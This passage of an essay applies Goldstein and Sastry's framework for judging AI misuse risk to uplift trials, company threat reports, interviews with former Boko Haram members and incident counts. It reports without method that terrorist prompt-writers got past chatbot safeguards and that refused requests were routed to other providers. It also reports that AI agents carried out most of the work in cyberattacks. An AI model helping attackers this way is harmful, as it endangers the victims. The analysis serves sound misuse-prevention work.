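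Phishing is one example. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A monitoring group saw attacks drop suddenly after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Some scammers may prefer clumsy messages, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

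That evidence on adoption is now old, and in the 2025 espionage campaign AI did most of the tactical work, which involved far more than writing emails. The criticism of benchmarks still holds. To estimate likelihood, testers need to know which part of an attack is slow or expensive, and then measure whether AI helps with that part.

### Who should run the tests

Performance testing has the same conflict of interest as red-teaming, and Goldstein and Sastry again favour independent testers with access to the companies' tools or premises. That access matters especially when a model does Y reliably only after further training, because outside testers then need permission to train the model, as well as the skill to do it well. Independent testers would also need strong security to protect the models, which large AI companies can more easily afford.

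Goldstein and Sastry want the tests to include, where possible, the defences an attacker would face. They also propose looking for regular patterns in how misuse-related abilities grow as models get larger, so that testers could forecast the next model's abilities.

Time is another obstacle. According to METR, companies often plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, separate from any one release, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be cheap. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials.

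Under this plan, some models would be in use for months before a trial showed how much they help. METR considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. The company can't tighten safeguards on a model that anyone can download, so that trial would have to come before release.

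## Observed use: who misuses the system, for what and how often?

In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including sharing child sexual abuse material. Goldstein and Sastry use the episode to show how badly experts can misjudge what people will do with a technology. Even with a perfect technical understanding of the encryption, the analysts would not have known which threat to prepare for.

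One common cause of mistakes in predicting misuse is mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. A system may also have abilities that nobody knew about at its release. The observed-use stage avoids some of this guesswork because researchers study what people have done with the system.

### Application, actor and frequency

Suppose researchers tested a language model because they feared that terrorist groups would use it to devise dangerous chemical mixtures. Goldstein and Sastry would have them look at three factors after the model's release: what people misuse it for (application), who misuses it (actor) and how often (frequency).

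Application is the specific form the misuse takes. The terrorists may be using the model for logistics, such as choosing the time and place of an attack or deciding how team members should communicate. Training the model to refuse questions about toxic compounds would not prevent that use.

The actor is whoever misuses the system. Researchers who expected terrorists to misuse the system might find that a state with little expertise in chemistry is asking it questions, in which case pressure from other governments may be a better response. Identifying the actor can be difficult, since investigators may trace an attack to an internet address without learning who was using it.

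An actor's skill, resources and intent all affect the likelihood of misuse, and experts disagree about which of them holds terrorists back. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If so, a chatbot with expert knowledge could make a large difference. The Washington think tank CSIS emphasizes habit more. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and low-tech methods often remain preferable because they are dependable. Few terrorists might therefore use a model, even one that does very well on chemistry tests.

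Frequency is how often the misuse happens. One terrorist asking about chemical weapons once is a very different problem from dozens of groups asking routinely and following up in ways that suggest they are acting on the answers.

### What AI companies can see

A company that runs its own model can look for misuse directly by analysing people's requests and the model's answers. Goldstein and Sastry note that the company could pay closer attention to suspicious users, to certain applications or to sensitive periods, such as the weeks around an election. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Its investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user was.

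Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. In one case, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

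For its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to estimate uplift from the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' operations. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. As for depth, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

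Nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison, so the estimates depend on investigators' judgment of what such criminals could have done without it. They are therefore weaker evidence of uplift than a trial with a control group, such as Active Site's, although they have the advantage of concerning real criminals.

Anthropic also describes five biological cases. It knows of no other company that has published evidence that its own platform may have been misused for biological weapons. Scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes, used or tried to use Claude for grant applications, experimental planning, data analysis and the redesign of toxins. Some of the research involved making viruses more dangerous. All of it could also have had medical or defensive value, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so these may not be cases of malicious use.

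The cases are still informative about actors and applications. The best-known uplift trials tested novices on laboratory tasks, whereas the users in these cases were trained scientists who often wanted help with planning and paperwork. Safeguards limited one scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller used a much stronger model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

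The cases strengthen the argument for testing how much AI helps experts, but they don't show that experts are a bigger danger than novices. Anthropic had looked specifically at institutions linked to adversarial states, and a search like that would not find a lone amateur. In one review of 30 days of these institutions' activity, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

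OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. Most of these followed long-standing tactics, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI explains in its summary of the findings, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation.

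One user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but even a refused request can be useful evidence of what an actor intends. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations, which let OpenAI see activity well beyond its own platform.

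### What investigators learn from people

Companies can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, so investigators have to look for other traces, such as discussions on criminal forums, leaked chats and purchase records, or talk to the people involved. Goldstein and Sastry cite CNN journalist Clarissa Ward, who found that workers at a Ghanaian disinformation business used phones rather than laptops and shared a rent-free apartment. Technical monitoring probably wouldn't have revealed these details.

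The most detailed recent work of this kind concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They said the group began using AI years ago, Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

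Juelich gives more detail in a podcast with two terrorism scholars (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*). The interviews cover 2023 to mid-2025. Commanders used chatbots to identify captured weapons, learn how to maintain them, plan attacks, improve explosives and work out why operations had failed. Only mid-ranking commanders and above had access, because the leaders did not trust their foot soldiers. Special units, trained by operatives linked to Islamic State, wrote the prompts and found ways past the safeguards. Even so, the group saw its shortage of skilled AI users as its main limitation.

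This is close to Goldstein and Sastry's hypothetical case, in which terrorists use AI for the practical side of ordinary attacks. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The findings partly support both GNET and CSIS. AI filled gaps in the group's expertise, but the group mainly used what it learned to get better at the kinds of attack it already carried out.

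The AI's help was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film to get its fighters across defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Other members died while experimenting with explosives, though Juelich could not establish whether the AI's advice was wrong or people had followed it incorrectly.

The recollections of 27 former Boko Haram members can't show how often the group used AI or how many attacks would have failed without it. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since the period Juelich studied. Juelich accepts that some have, but points out that people can still get around the safeguards on the latest models, and that Boko Haram's members switched to another provider when one refused. The group may not be typical, either. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, thinks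 al-Shabaab in Somalia is further behind in using AI, partly because it restricts phones and internet use to avoid detection during a US air campaign.

### Counting incidents

Researchers need collections of incidents to find patterns in misuse. An early example is *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), in which Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, analysed about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Imitating real people was among the most common tactics, and most of the misuse required little technical skill. Media reports are a convenient source, but they over-represent misuse that is visible and makes a good story, so a fake video of a politician is much more likely to appear in them than a private request for help with malware.

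*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger collection of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move around inside a compromised network. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic included only accounts it had enough detail on, so part of that increase could reflect which accounts its staff had investigated closely.

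On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

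In the framework's terms, frequency had risen while the application had changed little. A rise in frequency alone can still do a lot of damage, because a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks lets through 10 out of 1,000 but 50 out of 5,000. Part of the recorded rise may come from better detection, since an investigator who examines a victim's network can see the break-in but can't always tell whether an AI model was used.

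### What the records miss

Many cases of misuse go undetected, and these often differ from the known cases. Because of this selection effect, analysts can't account for the missing cases just by scaling up their totals. Suppose 900 careless people and 100 skilled people misuse a model. If the company catches half of the careless ones and 5 percent of the skilled ones, it finds 450 careless people and 5 skilled ones. Skilled people then make up a tenth of all offenders but only about 1 percent of the known cases. If the company got better at catching only the careless ones, skilled people would make up an even smaller share of its records.

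The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. In one of the biological cases, a platform that served virologists began sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records could therefore show fewer dangerous requests even if the research continued unchanged.

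Publication is also selective. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. The cases show what serious misuse looks like, but not how common each type is.

Goldstein and Sastry also warn against projecting from current systems to future ones. Only one case in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. The general public had no access to Mythos, so its absence is unsurprising. With Fable, the stronger safeguards may have worked, offenders may have found other models easier to use, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Whatever the explanation, the report is poor evidence of how people would use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

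People's behaviour can change too. The steady phishing figures of 2023 would have been a poor forecast of cybercrime in general in the autumn of 2026.

Relying on observed misuse also raises an ethical problem, because researchers can collect this evidence only once people have the system, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the people who might be harmed may have had no say in the decision to release the system.

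### Getting better evidence

When Goldstein and Sastry wrote their framework, no outside body verified that AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse, a gap they thought should be filled. An auditor could, for example, stage 100 harmless imitations of a known misuse and count how many the company notices. If it noticed 20 and had also caught 50 real cases, that would suggest about 250 real cases in total. Real offenders would probably be harder to catch than the auditor, so the true number could be higher.

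More monitoring means less privacy for everyone else, so Goldstein and Sastry call for research into methods that preserve privacy and for better classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests. The virologists' platform hid its requests by using a service that kept no record of their content, and Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. That is probably true, but retaining data would also affect customers with legitimate reasons for confidentiality.

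Monitoring requests is often not enough to identify propaganda. A political article may look innocent until someone posts it from hundreds of fake accounts, so Goldstein and Sastry also want better data on where AI-generated content ends up.

CSET's framework uses medicine and aviation as models for incident reporting, because their databases include near misses and events that caused no harm. It suggests dedicated funding for staff, uniform categories and, as long as reporting is voluntary, a trusted third party that accepts anonymous reports. In 2024, CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents, and in 2025 they set out what a mandatory report should contain. Aviation is an imperfect model for malicious use. A pilot may report a near miss to help others avoid it, but a criminal has no such motive, so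 most reports would have to come from victims, companies and investigators.

Forecasting could help with the problem of projection. Goldstein and Sastry suggest large surveys of AI researchers, or the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions independently and then revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Training can improve forecasters' results, but past forecasts have a poor record, which is a reason not to rely on forecasting too heavily.

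### Feedback between stages, and AI agents

Anthropic's work on conventional weapons shows how observed misuse can feed back into testing. Its investigators found people using Claude to develop software for rockets, drones and other weapons. Alongside its report on them, the company created new tests of how well its models can do such work.

The framework mainly assumes a human user, so its actor factor is harder to apply to an operation like the ShinyHunters affiliate's attack on the software provider and its 200 customers. The attackers also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In most of Anthropic's cyber cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, so the intent was human even though much of the skill came from the model.

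An investigator can no longer infer much about attackers' expertise from the quality of an attack. Among the 832 accounts Anthropic studied, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Some attackers ran their agents with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity seemed to come from those customers. An assessor would now have to record what the people decided, what the agents did and whose account they used to describe the actor properly.

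AI agents also make the frequency of misuse harder to measure. One Russian-speaking criminal used them to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating the same method with small changes. Depending on their counting rules, analysts could record this as one campaign or about thirty attacks.
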